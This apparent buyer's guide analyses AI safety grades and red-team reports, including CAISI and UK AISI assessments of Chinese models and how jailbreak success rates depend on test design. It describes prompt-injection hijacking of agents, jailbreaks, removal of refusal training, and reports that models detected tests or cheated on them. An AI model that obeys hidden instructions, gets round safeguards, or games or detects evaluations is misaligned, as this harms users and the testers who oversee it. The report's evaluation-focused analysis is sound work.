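Buyers therefore can't tell from the Index which model to choose. As eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out, its scores don't certify the safety of individual models. Google DeepMind has one grade for all its models, even though their cheating rates differ widely in Gray Swan's test. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did better than Meta on current harms, but Meta finished above them because of its grades in other domains. Some indicators, such as whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence,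 may not matter to a buyer.

Disclosure also affects the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that reviewers relied largely on public documents and reporting, supplemented by a survey that five of the nine companies completed. Those five ranked highest. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, but silence also leaves reviewers with less evidence, and companies get credit for answering under one indicator. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it can't verify what companies tell it.

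In a vendor risk assessment, the Index is most useful as evidence of whether the supplier lets outsiders test its models, protects whistleblowers and keeps its commitments. These practices matter when a buyer expects to depend on a company for years, even though they don't predict how often a particular model will fail.

### AILuminate and relative grades

AILuminate comes from MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that develops AI benchmarks. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 categories of hazard: violent crime, non-violent crime, sex-related crime, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, suicide and self-harm, intellectual property, privacy, defamation, hate, sexual content, and specialised advice, such as health or legal advice. The official test uses 12,000 private prompts per language, and MLCommons publishes another 12,000 for practice. The model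 gives one response to each prompt. MLCommons leaves out bias and other problems that may appear only over a longer conversation.

Four of the five grades compare a system with a reference system. The last column of the table gives the grade boundaries in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*. These boundaries imply that the reference system gave harmful responses about 15.4% of the time.

| Grade | Harmful responses | Range when the reference rate is 15.4% |
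|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1%, whatever the reference rate | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference rate | 0.1% to 7.7% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference rate | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Above 46.3% |

The grade names sound more reassuring than the rates of harmful responses they represent. On this scale, a system that gives a harmful response to one prompt in five is graded Good. The Very Good grade covers a wide range, with a system at the bottom giving about 77 times as many harmful responses as one at the top.

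A relative grade can also change when the tested system hasn't. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful responses to 6% of prompts. It would be graded Very Good against a reference system with a rate of 15%. If MLCommons chose a better reference system, the chatbot's grade would fall to Good at a reference rate of 5% and to Fair at 3%.

The 0.1% threshold for Excellent is absolute. It doesn't depend on how other systems perform, so any number of models could meet it, but none has in the published jailbreak results. The AI Safety Index also uses absolute standards, which is why its highest-scoring company can get a C+.

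Relative grades are useful for comparing two models and tracking progress across an industry, but less useful for deciding whether any model is good enough. A hospital that could accept harmful responses to at most 1% of prompts would need to know the model's measured rate, because a grade of Very Good allows up to 7.7%. An absolute threshold directly shows whether a model is good enough, but only if there is a good reason for setting it at that level.

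The same letter can also mean different things in different ratings. In September 2025, 54% of the models on RiskRubric had an A or a B, and the median score was 81 out of 100. No company has an overall grade of A or B in the AI Safety Index. A supplier could truthfully advertise an A from RiskRubric and leave out a D from the AI Safety Index.

### What AILuminate's jailbreak test found

MLCommons tested 39 systems with ordinary harmful prompts and then with jailbreaks. It calls the drop between the two results the "Resilience Gap". Grades fell for 35 systems. 29 lost one grade and six lost two, including five that went from Good to Poor. No system scored above Good with jailbreaks.

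The other four systems' scores also fell, but not far enough to change their letter grades. A buyer who saw only the letters would think that jailbreaks had no effect on these systems.

The program that scores the responses also adds uncertainty to the grades. MLCommons reports that it had a false-safe rate of 17.1% and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7%. With errors that large, a system close to a grade boundary could easily get the wrong grade.

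This jailbreak test is still a draft. MLCommons hides the names of the systems while a benchmark is in development, so buyers can't yet use the results to choose between products. The ordinary safety test already has named results for English and French. MLCommons had benchmarked 109 models across the whole family of tests by 2026, according to its *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, and was still developing its tests for agents. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all belong to the working group behind AILuminate. Their participation makes developers more likely to accept the results, but it also gives these companies some influence over how their own models are tested.

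### The case for and against a single grade

A single grade lets people who can't interpret an attack success rate take part in choosing a model. A finance director can see that one model has a B and another a D, and ask why the company wants to buy the second. Arnault Chazareix, an engineering manager at the security company GitGuardian, told ReversingLabs that most people currently do nothing, and that RiskRubric was probably better than that.

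Grades may also push developers to improve. The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure" to counter the commercial pressure to neglect safety. Consistent with this, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, though approaching American and European legal deadlines may have mattered more. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development, and xAI, for the first time, did not return the survey. If a poor grade makes a company stop cooperating, the next edition will have less evidence about it.

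The main objection to combined ratings is that a good average can hide a serious weakness. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports results for commercial models in ten areas. Their average safety score was 95.7% on misinformation but only 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. The average of those two scores is 60%, about 36 points away from each.

The same thing could happen with RiskRubric. A hypothetical model that scored 20 for privacy and 95 for everything else would get an overall score of 80 under a simple weighted average with the original weights. Hugging Face suggests that buyers could set a minimum of 75, which this model would pass despite being a very poor choice for handling medical records.

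A minimum for each important category would catch the problem. John Carberry of the security company Xcape gave ReversingLabs the example of a rule against any model that scores below a B for security or privacy. He also warned that developers might optimise a model for the leaderboard without fixing the underlying flaws. Category minimums wouldn't prevent that, but they would stop a developer from making up for a weak category with higher scores in easier ones.

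## Reports on single models by governments and outside testers

A buyer who wants more detail than a letter grade may find a report on the model it is considering. Governments, security firms and rival developers publish these, and developers describe outside tests in their own model reports. A report on one model usually explains its methods better than a ranking does. But the tester chooses which other models to compare that model with and how to run each one, and those choices can affect the result as much as the attacks do.

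### DeepSeek in September 2025

On September 30, 2025, CAISI, the US testing centre within NIST, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1). It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's news release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US models. CAISI considered R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the other two presumably did no better.

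Agents running on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times more likely than those on leading US models to follow a hijacker's instructions. The release gives this ratio without the two rates, which could be 6% and 0.5%, or 60% and 5%. A company deciding whether to let an agent read its email would need the actual rates from the full report.

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains that CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's service. The results therefore apply to the model a company would download, and DeepSeek's service might block more. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4, so CAISI presumably tested those models through services that may have had filters. Those filters could account for part of the gap. But TechRepublic gives only a range for the US models, 5% to 12%. If that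 range includes gpt-oss, which is open-weight like DeepSeek's models, filters explain little of the gap.

The same news release quotes Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, as saying the result shows "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." But CAISI had tested only three models, all from one Chinese company, and a jailbreak rate can't show whether a country is a reliable supplier. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, so the choice of targets is political even when the measurements are sound. A buyer shouldn't conclude that an American model is safer just because CAISI hasn't published a critical report on it.

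CAISI's later findings haven't always supported the same message. In its 2025 release, CAISI said that one US model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) found the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the most comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks.

The V4 Pro report has no safeguard tests, but it shows how much a model's apparent capability can depend on who selects the benchmarks, even if nobody misreports a result. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as US models released two months earlier. CAISI used a set it had committed to in advance, including some private tests, and found V4 Pro closer to a US model released eight months earlier.

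### GLM-5.2 in July 2026

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is more useful to a buyer because it covers several kinds of attack and describes how CAISI ran them. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model on June 16, 2026. CAISI finished its assessment on July 8 and, according to its summary (CAISI, 2026), published it on July 17.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 for hijacking by running it as an agent in a simulated office and hiding instructions in its emails, calendar events and documents. It started with 31 public attacks, picked the one that worked best against each model on a practice set, and tested that attack on new examples. The attack picked for GLM-5.2 did not hijack it in any of the new examples.

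CAISI then used an automated system that searched for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of attack than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US models. This adaptive test used only one malicious task and one place to hide the injection, so it is weak evidence about injections in general.

Whether GLM-5.2 refused to help with cyberattacks depended on how the testers asked. CAISI wrote 30 clearly malicious chat requests and tried each one both plainly and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most of them either way. CAISI also gave it 10 agent tasks that involved developing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. These tasks did not state a malicious purpose, and the model refused none of them. Security professionals also write exploits to test their own systems, so this isn't purely a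 failure, but an attacker could get the same help by leaving out the reason for the request.

GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the US models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. In both biology and cyber, jailbreaks often made the model's answers less detailed, so the compliance rate alone would overstate what an attacker gained.

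CAISI turned off the filters around the US models when it measured capabilities, to see the most they could do, but left them on for the safeguard and hijacking tests, where it used Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as the public gets them. It ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 on its own servers and added no filters. The safeguard results therefore compare an American service with a Chinese model that a company downloads and uses as it is. Many companies could realistically face that choice, but the comparison doesn't show which developer trained its model better. CAISI also warns that Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

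The most important limit is that someone who runs their own copy of any open-weight model can remove its refusal training, for example with a technique called abliteration. CAISI tested the model only with prompts, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

A company that deploys GLM-5.2 can still learn something from the jailbreak results, because customers who chat with its copy can't alter the weights. The results are much less informative for a government worried about criminals, who can download the model and alter the weights themselves.

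### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. A week later, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested what the model could do in a cyberattack and did not run separate jailbreak or hijacking tests. Their only finding about K3's safeguards was that the safeguards didn't stop the model from attempting the attacks it was given.

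The ExploitBench test measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading US models. K3 never achieved the most severe result, running arbitrary code on the target, which the leading US models achieved for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

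The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. TechInformed points out that the later steps require more specialist knowledge, so K3 was further from the end than "17 out of 32" suggests. K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed models had managed six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI gave K3 a way into the network and included no defenders. One success under these conditions shows that K3 can attack a small, poorly defended system, but not how often it would succeed against a real company.

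The evaluators had turned off the US models' filters, so the 76.2% doesn't reflect what the public could get from those models. An attacker might prefer K3, which scores 32.2% but doesn't refuse, to a much stronger model that blocks the request. The report doesn't compare K3 with the US models with their filters on, which would probably be more relevant to someone worried about misuse.

UK AISI and CAISI call their findings preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so that estimate has a wider margin of error than those for the other models. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score in the joint report also differs from the 21.4% in CAISI's own assessment, published six days earlier, so K3 and GLM-5.2 are best compared using the joint report's figures for both.

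### Tests by private firms and rivals

After Moonshot made K3's weights public on July 27, Anzen Research, a private auditor, looked for problems that the two institutes had not covered. Its measures of misalignment and persuasion changed several-fold between two configurations of the model. Some of the refusal scores partly reflected the filters of the company hosting K3. K3 also showed signs of detecting the test almost every time, which makes good behaviour harder to interpret because a model might act differently when it treats the situation as real. Anzen published its logs and settings, so others can check its conclusions.

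At least four groups with different interests tested Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product and chose the attacks, so a buyer should look for outside support for this comparison. FAR.AI's search in July provides some, since it found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5.

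Government testers and a security firm, as well as a rival developer, have found GLM-5.3 good at cyberattacks. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI, in an assessment published on September 17, called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security firm Irregular had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 multi-stage attacks. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In an assessment published on October 30, Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

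Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. Pogorelec (2026) reports that this happened in evaluations separate from the attack scenarios. Readers who see only the headline, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, might wrongly assume that the model cheated in the three attacks it completed.

### From test results to purchasing rules

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. In their foreword, the chairs cite NIST's finding about GLM-5.3 and the Anthropic test, which they attribute to "an American frontier AI developer". The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) adds that anyone can strip the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

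The report makes 12 recommendations. They include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). The chairs also want systematic evaluations of Chinese models and an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product. None of this is law yet, but companies seeking federal contracts would be wise to start on the list now. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

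The test results support part of the chairs' argument. Several testers found that GLM-5.3 is capable of cyberattacks, and its open weights let users remove its safeguards. But the chairs also write that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap". Red-team tests can't confirm or refute this claim, because it is about how developers trained their models. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, quotes industry experts who call the inquiry "politically driven", but that doesn't refute the test results.

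The chairs also write that Chinese models may differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". If so, no good test result could clear a Chinese model, which may be why they recommend a rule based on origin. But the same uncertainty applies to American models, and origin is a poor predictor of how well a model resists attacks. In Gray Swan's injection test, NVIDIA's American Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worse than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, yet a ban on Chinese models would exclude Kimi and allow Nemotron. The ban might still make sense as protection against espionage or dependence on a rival country, but justifying it on those grounds would require evidence about those risks.

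Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China, according to IANS. CAISI's tests of downloaded weights most closely match this arrangement, although customising a model can change how it behaves.

The foreword's other technical claims also need checking. The chairs write that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. Barry's estimate for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. The chairs rely on a comparison with one American model from five months earlier, while Barry uses an index of cyber ability.

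### China's anonymised tests

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a body under China's industry ministry, has run AI safety evaluations since 2024. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), from the political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI, describes CAICT's July 2025 assessment of 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model as having controllable risk, three as low-risk, nine as medium-risk and two as high-risk.

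Most of the published results don't name the model. A buyer considering a Qwen model therefore knows that two of the 15 models were high-risk, but not whether that model was one of them. CAICT also reported that harmful output from an unnamed Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% under attack. That is a tripling, which could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

These results are still useful for research because they show that an official Chinese tester found serious weaknesses in leading Chinese models. Anonymity may also make companies more willing to take part. But a buyer can't use an anonymous result to choose a product.

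CAICT did name DeepSeek R1 in a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group. They found sensitive content in 6% of the model's reasoning. Official testers don't all agree on what counts as a fault. CAISI marks models down for repeating Chinese Communist Party narratives. If CAICT's sensitive categories include political content, the same change could improve a developer's result in one country and worsen it in the other.

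The 2026 round should be more informative. Companies register their models, and CAICT planned to test them in June and July, then issue certificates and publish the results. But entry is voluntary, so a company with a weak model can stay out.

### Outside tests in developers' own reports

CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission to download its weights. Testing a closed model before release does require the developer's cooperation, and the developer then usually describes the results in its own model report. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compiled what eight companies had published or told it about these arrangements:

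| Developer and model | Outside testers | Longest access before release | Deepest access | Who publishes the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Not stated | Early versions | Testers, after company review; Anthropic also summarises |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organisations | Two to three weeks | No refusal training or filters | Testers, with approval for tests before release; OpenAI also publishes excerpts |
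| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Three to five weeks | Filters off | Google DeepMind |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | More than five weeks | No refusal training or filters | Testers, after company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | CAICT | Not stated | No refusal training or filters | Testers, without approval after release |

The institute found no mention of outside tests for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

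The developer usually chooses the tester, who may hope for more work. Google DeepMind told the institute that it pays its testers for their time. Payment doesn't make a test worthless, since companies pay their financial auditors too. But readers can't check for conflicts of interest when the testers are anonymous. Even named testers can have ties to the developer. OpenAI's nine named testers include Microsoft, a major investor in the company, and Gray Swan, whose co-founder sits on OpenAI's board.

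Outside testers also have limited time. The longest access OpenAI gave them to GPT-5 was at most three weeks, less than the 20 business days suggested in the EU Code of Practice. A tester with less time will probably find fewer failures, so a clean result from a short test is weaker evidence than the same result from a long one. Anthropic gave the UK institute an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 22, 2025, a week before the public release. Anthropic rechecked outside testers' initial findings on both the early and final versions, which helps show whether they still applied to the released model.

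What testers can learn depends on their access to the model. They can use a model without refusal training to measure how much harm someone could do if every safeguard failed, but they need the finished product to measure how easily the safeguards fail. OpenAI gave testers several kinds of access, including the model with its normal filters, so they could examine both. When a model report says only that outside experts found a low risk, the reader needs to know which version they tested.

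The developer usually makes the final decision about what its own report says. OpenAI agrees on excerpts with its testers but decides what goes into its system card. METR, a non-profit that tested GPT-5, published its full report separately, so readers can see what OpenAI left out. Google DeepMind's testers chose their own methods and then gave the company all their data and analyses. Google's staff rated the severity of the findings and wrote the published reports, which don't name the testers.

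Good terms of access don't guarantee a safe model. xAI reported the longest access in the table and some of the deepest, yet FAR.AI found more universal jailbreaks in the later Grok 4.5 than in any other model it tested. The answers in the table come from the companies themselves and describe models from 2025, so a buyer should ask what access testers had to the model now on offer and when they tested it. OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5 ended after staff across the company had started using the model, too late to prevent harm from that internal use. xAI and Z.ai said their tests finished before broad internal use.

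### Proposals for independent audits

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists argues that AI safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on evaluators the companies choose. This is overstated, since CAISI and FAR.AI have tested models on their own initiative, but it fairly describes most testing before release. The federation proposes a central body that would accredit evaluators and provide funding, which should make evaluators less dependent on the companies they assess.

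Audit reports could also state how thorough the audit was. In January 2026, the policy researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A buyer could see that a three-week test of one model belongs near the bottom of the scale. The level would describe the quality of the evidence, so a very thorough audit could still find that a model is dangerous.

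Microsoft wants independent assessment by qualified third parties alongside mandatory government tests, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. This would concentrate scarce experts on the most capable models, but it would be less useful to a company worried mainly about an ordinary model leaking customer data.

Accreditation also has drawbacks. If the requirements are expensive to meet, a few large firms could end up doing most of the testing, and small groups that find unusual failures might lose access. Continuous checking requires developers to let outsiders into systems they have good reason to protect from theft. These seem like problems to manage when designing an audit scheme. The current arrangement, in which developers choose their testers and often edit the results, is hard to defend as permanent.

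### How much testers should publish

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that in August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing leading models but had not released it. The group Protect Democracy filed a records request and a lawsuit to obtain it. Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government responded with 132 pages, which he considered a very partial disclosure.

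Testers have good reasons to keep some details secret. Anyone who reads a working jailbreak can use it, at least until the developer fixes the flaw, and nobody can recall an open-weight model to fix it. If testers publish their questions, developers can train on them. Even a headline can help attackers, because criminals who read that GLM-5.3 is the most cyber-capable open-weight model learn which one to download.

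When a model's name and the test method are kept secret, buyers can't avoid a weak model, and outside researchers can't find mistakes in the method. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people shouldn't have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

Testers can avoid much of the conflict between openness and security by withholding the attacks and publishing the rest. CAISI kept its hijacking test private but disclosed the number of public attacks, the comparison models and the settings. Those details are very useful to buyers without giving attackers much help. A framework for deciding which models need testing, and for what, is closer to a regulation than to a jailbreak, so the case for keeping all of it secret is weak. Some thresholds or classified methods may still need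 protection.

NIST has been more open with its technical guidance. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on November 24, NIST asked for public comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability that AI gives a person. NIST calls the centre CAISSI on that page, so anyone looking for the centre's latest reports may need to search under both names.

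### A checklist for reading a report

These questions apply to any report on a single model. If a report lacks an answer to one, a buyer should ask the supplier and keep the reply, even a refusal, with its risk assessment.

1. Do the model's name, version and release date match the product on offer? A host may run a compressed copy that behaves differently.
2. Did the testers use the developer's service, another company's service or their own servers, and which of these will the buyer use?
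3. Which safeguards were on for each result, both for the model and for those in the comparison?
4. Did the testers measure capability, resistance to jailbreaks or resistance to injections? The title may not make this clear.
5. Could the buyer actually choose one of the comparison models, at a similar price and with similar hosting?
6. What rates and counts lie behind a phrase such as "12 times more likely", and does one success in several tries count as a success?
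7. Who selected the benchmarks, and did they do so before seeing the results?
8. Who chose the tester, who paid, and what else does the tester sell?
9. How long did the tester have, and did it test the final version?
10. Who could edit or block the text, and has the tester published its own account?
11. What did the testers withhold, and does the reason apply to everything that is missing?
12. Which measurement supports each statement by a politician or an executive?
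13. Has a tester with different interests found the same thing?

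## When two models' attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates published in red-team reports often don't support the conclusion that the model with the lower rate is safer, because the two rates estimate different quantities.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Their argument starts with a drug trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. The figures describe the patients in the trial, but doctors use them to estimate how future patients will do. If the trial had followed one group for two years and the other for three, doctors would reject the comparison. Recruiting more patients wouldn't help, because the mismatch isn't due to chance.

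An attack success rate is also an estimate, and four choices determine what it estimates:

- the success criterion, *s*, which defines the responses that really count as misbehaviour
- the spread of goals, *D*, meaning the range of harmful requests that matter and how much weight each one gets
- the attack conditions, *C*, such as how much the attacker can spend and whether they can practise on the target itself
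- the rule for combining attempts, which might require a success on the only try or just one success in hundreds

Together, these choices determine the attack success probability, α. This is the chance that an attack achieves a goal picked at random from *D*, under the conditions *C* and the chosen rule, where *s* is the criterion for success. A test can only approximate α.

Two models' attack success rates can be compared if both tests are meant to measure the same kind of quantity and each test measures its own quantity accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues call these conditions conceptual coherence and measurement validity. If the tests measure different kinds of quantity, the rates aren't comparable even when the judge classifies every response correctly.

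The success criterion alone can change an attack success rate a great deal. *The State of Adversarial AI Safety 2026* (2026), from the independent research project Failure First, scores the same 5,865 responses in three ways. The success rate is 21.9% under a strict criterion, 34.2% under a broad one and 43.0% when counting responses it considers "functionally dangerous". If one tester published a strict rate for a model and another published a broad rate, the model would look over 50% more vulnerable in the second tester's results.

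The goals can be just as misleading, because some prompts meant to break a policy don't. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected 160 prompts from an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, who had meant each one to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, OpenAI's policy clearly prohibits answering one and clearly allows answering two, and the other seven are borderline. Without any jailbreak, the 160 prompts were counted as successful attacks between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model. Many of these successes were probably models answering ordinary questions.

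Scores from benchmarks with the same name may not be comparable either. HELM's version of HarmBench leaves out the original's 16 attack methods and, according to AIMS, also uses a different judge. Its scores therefore can't be compared with those from a paper that followed the original method.

The table breaks down four published results in the same way.

| Result | Goals | Attack | How attempts combine |
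|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.4% (Gray Swan, November 2026) | Help with chemical weapons | Jailbreaks in single messages and longer conversations | Chance of success in one attempt |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 2.5% (Gray Swan, December 2026) | Turning an agent against its user | Prompt injections | At least one success in 15 attacks |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash, 44.2% (Arena, December 2026) | Cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy | None added by the tester | Average over single runs |
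| Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 (FAR.AI, July 2026) | Weapons and cyberattacks | Static jailbreaks | An attack counts if it works on 75% of the goals in a field |

Nobody could rank these four models from these figures. Each figure is useful only next to others from the same test.

### How counting attempts changes the rate

Testers often leave out the rule for combining attempts, so it is easy to overlook. Chouldechova and colleagues take an example from a study by Huang and colleagues, which compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, a 2023 model. Huang and colleagues' own method succeeded on 89% of requests, and GCG, a well-known rival, succeeded on 31%.

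The new method sends the model the unchanged request and generates eight responses under each of 49 settings, such as different degrees of randomness, for a total of 392. A program picks the most promising response, and the judge scores it. GCG takes 500 steps to refine a string of text that is added to the request. Huang and colleagues then generated only one response with the final string, so GCG had one chance per request, compared with 392 for the new method.

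If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the same model would have an attack success rate of 1% when only one attempt is made and 98% when a single success in 392 attempts is enough. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would test 392 of the 500 strings GCG produced during its search.

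A partial rerun of the experiment tested whether the unusual settings themselves made the models less safe. At each of the 49 settings, it collected 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests. The success rate for single responses stayed around 20%, except at the highest levels of randomness. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose as randomness increased.

This happened because randomness spread the successes over more requests. Many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance to a small one. Small chances matter a lot when the tester counts the best of many tries. A request with a 2% chance per try has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 tries.

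In another rerun, Chouldechova and colleagues used the 160 prompts from Chu's study, which had compared 17 jailbreak methods with a baseline of plain requests. Chu's study allowed each jailbreak roughly 50 tries per request but tried each plain request only once. The plain requests succeeded 31% of the time against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in the study. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated each plain request 50 times at high randomness, at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%.

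The 83% isn't strictly comparable with the 88%, because the two teams used different judges. It also doesn't measure danger, because many of the 160 prompts are harmless and Llama 2 is far behind current models. But the rerun shows that repetition alone can account for much of a jailbreak's apparent success. A vendor that advertises a new attack, or a defence against one, should show results for plain requests with the same number of tries.

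A single contest can produce two very different figures for attack success. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) describes attacks on 50 agents from ten leading developers on Gray Swan's contest platform. Its summary gives an attack success rate of 100%, but also reports one policy violation in every 25 chats, or 4%. The 100% presumably means that attackers eventually succeeded against every target. Both figures can be accurate, but a security salesperson would probably quote the first and a developer the second.

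Readers can rarely convert one kind of rate into the other. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. Readers often can't correct a mismatch afterwards unless the tester recorded the results in great detail. A buyer who commissions a test should therefore ask for a record of every attempt at every request, so that the results can later be compared under either rule.

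### Arena's five-run figures

Using the formula to fill in a missing rate can give a badly wrong figure, as Arena's December 2026 leaderboard shows. Arena ran every request five times, so it could count both successful single runs and requests that succeeded at least once in five runs.

The average compliance rate in a single run was 15%. If every run had an independent 15% chance of compliance, the chance of at least one compliance in five runs would be 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. The actual five-run rate was 28.8%, according to 凤凰网科技.

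Part of that gap comes from averaging over 15 different agents, because the formula gives a lower result when applied to each agent separately and then averaged. Looking at a single model avoids this problem. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash complied in 44.2% of single runs, from which the formula predicts about 95% over five runs, but the actual figure was 68.3%.

The likely explanation is that requests differ in difficulty. An agent may refuse a blatant request every time but sometimes comply with a request for a slightly suspicious letter. Repeated tries then add little, because the blatant request keeps failing and the other often succeeds on the first try. The Llama 2 rerun fits this explanation. With a 31% chance of success per try on every request, 50 tries would have succeeded on practically all of them instead of 83%, although the higher randomness also affected that result.

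The table shows three invented agents, each facing 100 requests.

| Invented agent | 1 run | 5 runs | 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complies with 30 requests half the time and never with the other 70 | 15% | 29% | 30% |
| B complies with every request 15% of the time | 15% | 56% | Almost 100% |
| C complies with every request 10% of the time | 10% | 41% | 99% |

Agents A and B have the same average attack success rate in a single run, but a persistent attacker can get B to do almost anything. Agent A comes close to Arena's two averages, though many other patterns would fit them too. Agent C looks the safest after one run but is clearly worse than A after five, so which of two models ranks as safer can depend on the number of attempts.

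A buyer therefore can't work out the effect of persistence from one average. The formula does give an upper limit for an attacker who only repeats one randomly chosen request, but not for one who learns from each refusal, because later attempts may have a better chance than earlier ones.

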